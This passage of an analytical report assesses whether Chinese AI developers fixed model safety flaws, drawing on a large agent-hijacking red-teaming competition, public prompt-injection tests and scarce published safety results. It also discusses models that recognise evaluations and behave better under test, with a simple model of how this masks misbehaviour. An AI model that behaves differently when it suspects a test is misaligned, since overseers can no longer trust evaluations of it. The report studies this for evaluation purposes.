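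CAISI has not said that it shared any private test with DeepSeek, though it does share some work with developers. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a joint study with the company Gray Swan, the UK's AI Security Institute and several unnamed "frontier AI labs." More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 models and succeeded at least once against each.

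In that competition, attacks that worked on more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but attacks developed on weaker models were less likely to work on robust ones. A developer with a weaker model, such as DeepSeek, could therefore have learned a lot from attacks that had beaten a stronger one. CAISI was to receive the attack data and planned to use it to improve its measurements. The post does not mention plans to share the attacks with developers outside the study.

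CAISI has good reason to keep its tests private, since DeepSeek could train a model on any questions it received. But CAISI could give the developer half of its scenarios and keep the other half for the retest. If the model improved equally on both halves, the fix would extend beyond the questions the developer had seen. Political distrust may prevent such an arrangement between an American agency and a Chinese company. SCSP's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a communication channel for incidents involving superintelligence. That channel is for emergencies between governments and would not cover a poor jailbreak score.

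However, DeepSeek did not need CAISI's questions to start work. In earlier experiments, CAISI had used AgentDojo, a public set of hijacking tests from ETH Zurich that covers office work, travel, Slack and banking. DeepSeek could have run these tests on each new version and published the results.

### Too few published results

If developers published safety results with every release, readers could spot fixes that were never announced. Chinese developers have rarely done this. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarizes a Reuters article on a count by SemiAnalysis, an American research firm. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and September 15, 2026.

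| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result it could match to the model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The other 13 releases apparently came with some safety information but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model.

Comparing a model with its predecessor requires results for both. If the 31 results were scattered at random among the 857 releases, we would expect only about one pair of consecutive releases to both have results. The results probably cluster, because a company that publishes once is more likely to publish again, but they are comparable only if the developer used the same test both times. DeepSeek has published safety results for R1 and V3 but no obviously comparable figure for V4.

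The count may make Chinese developers look more secretive than they are about their most important models. Companies like Alibaba release many sizes and variants of the same model, and 857 releases must include many that few people use. China Economic Review also notes that companies could have tested models privately. The count stopped before Tencent published its system card for Hy4 and before Concordia published its assessment of V4 Pro.

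None of this helps establish whether the developers fixed a problem in 2025. DeepSeek or Alibaba may have corrected a flaw found in private tests without publishing the results. Their low disclosure is therefore not evidence that they fixed nothing, though it largely explains why the question is so hard to answer.

### Models that recognize a test

More published results would not fully solve the problem, because newer models may behave better when they recognize a test. Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore, studied this evaluation awareness in models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. It adapted an Anthropic test that places a model in a fictional situation that threatens its goals or continued operation. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American ones within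 a few months.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 60%, Z.ai's GLM 5.1 scored 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17%, according to the news page of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. Claude 4.5 Opus, an American model, scored nearly 80%. The researchers attributed V4 Pro's low score to weaker reasoning rather than better alignment. Even so, V4 Pro's written reasoning sometimes included statements that the scenario was probably fictional.

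Clement Neo, the lab's founder, warned that developers' tests "might not reflect the actual behaviour of a model once it gets deployed." A simple calculation shows how this could imitate a fix. Suppose that a model misbehaves with probability m when it thinks a situation is real, and never misbehaves when it recognizes a test, which it does with probability r. A tester will then measure

misbehavior rate = (1 − r) × m

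If m is 50% and the model recognizes 17% of tests, the tester will measure 41.5%. If the next version has the same m but recognizes 60% of tests, the tester will measure 20%. The measured rate has fallen by more than half, but people who use the new version will see no improvement.

Real models are unlikely to be this consistent, and a model that recognizes a test may sometimes behave worse. But something like this could have affected the comparison between V4 Pro's April and August versions. Neo Research published its results in June, so its 17% must refer to the April version. Concordia found that the August version often recognized Agentic-Misalignment, which is probably the same Anthropic test that Neo Research adapted. If awareness rose between the two versions, some of the apparent improvement may have come from the model getting better at spotting tests. The two groups measured awareness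 separately, so their results can't show whether awareness rose.

Test awareness would more likely lead a model to refuse a harmful request than to answer it, so it explains a good score better than a bad one. V4 Pro's failure against a three-year-old jailbreak is therefore stronger evidence about its safeguards than its improved scores are.
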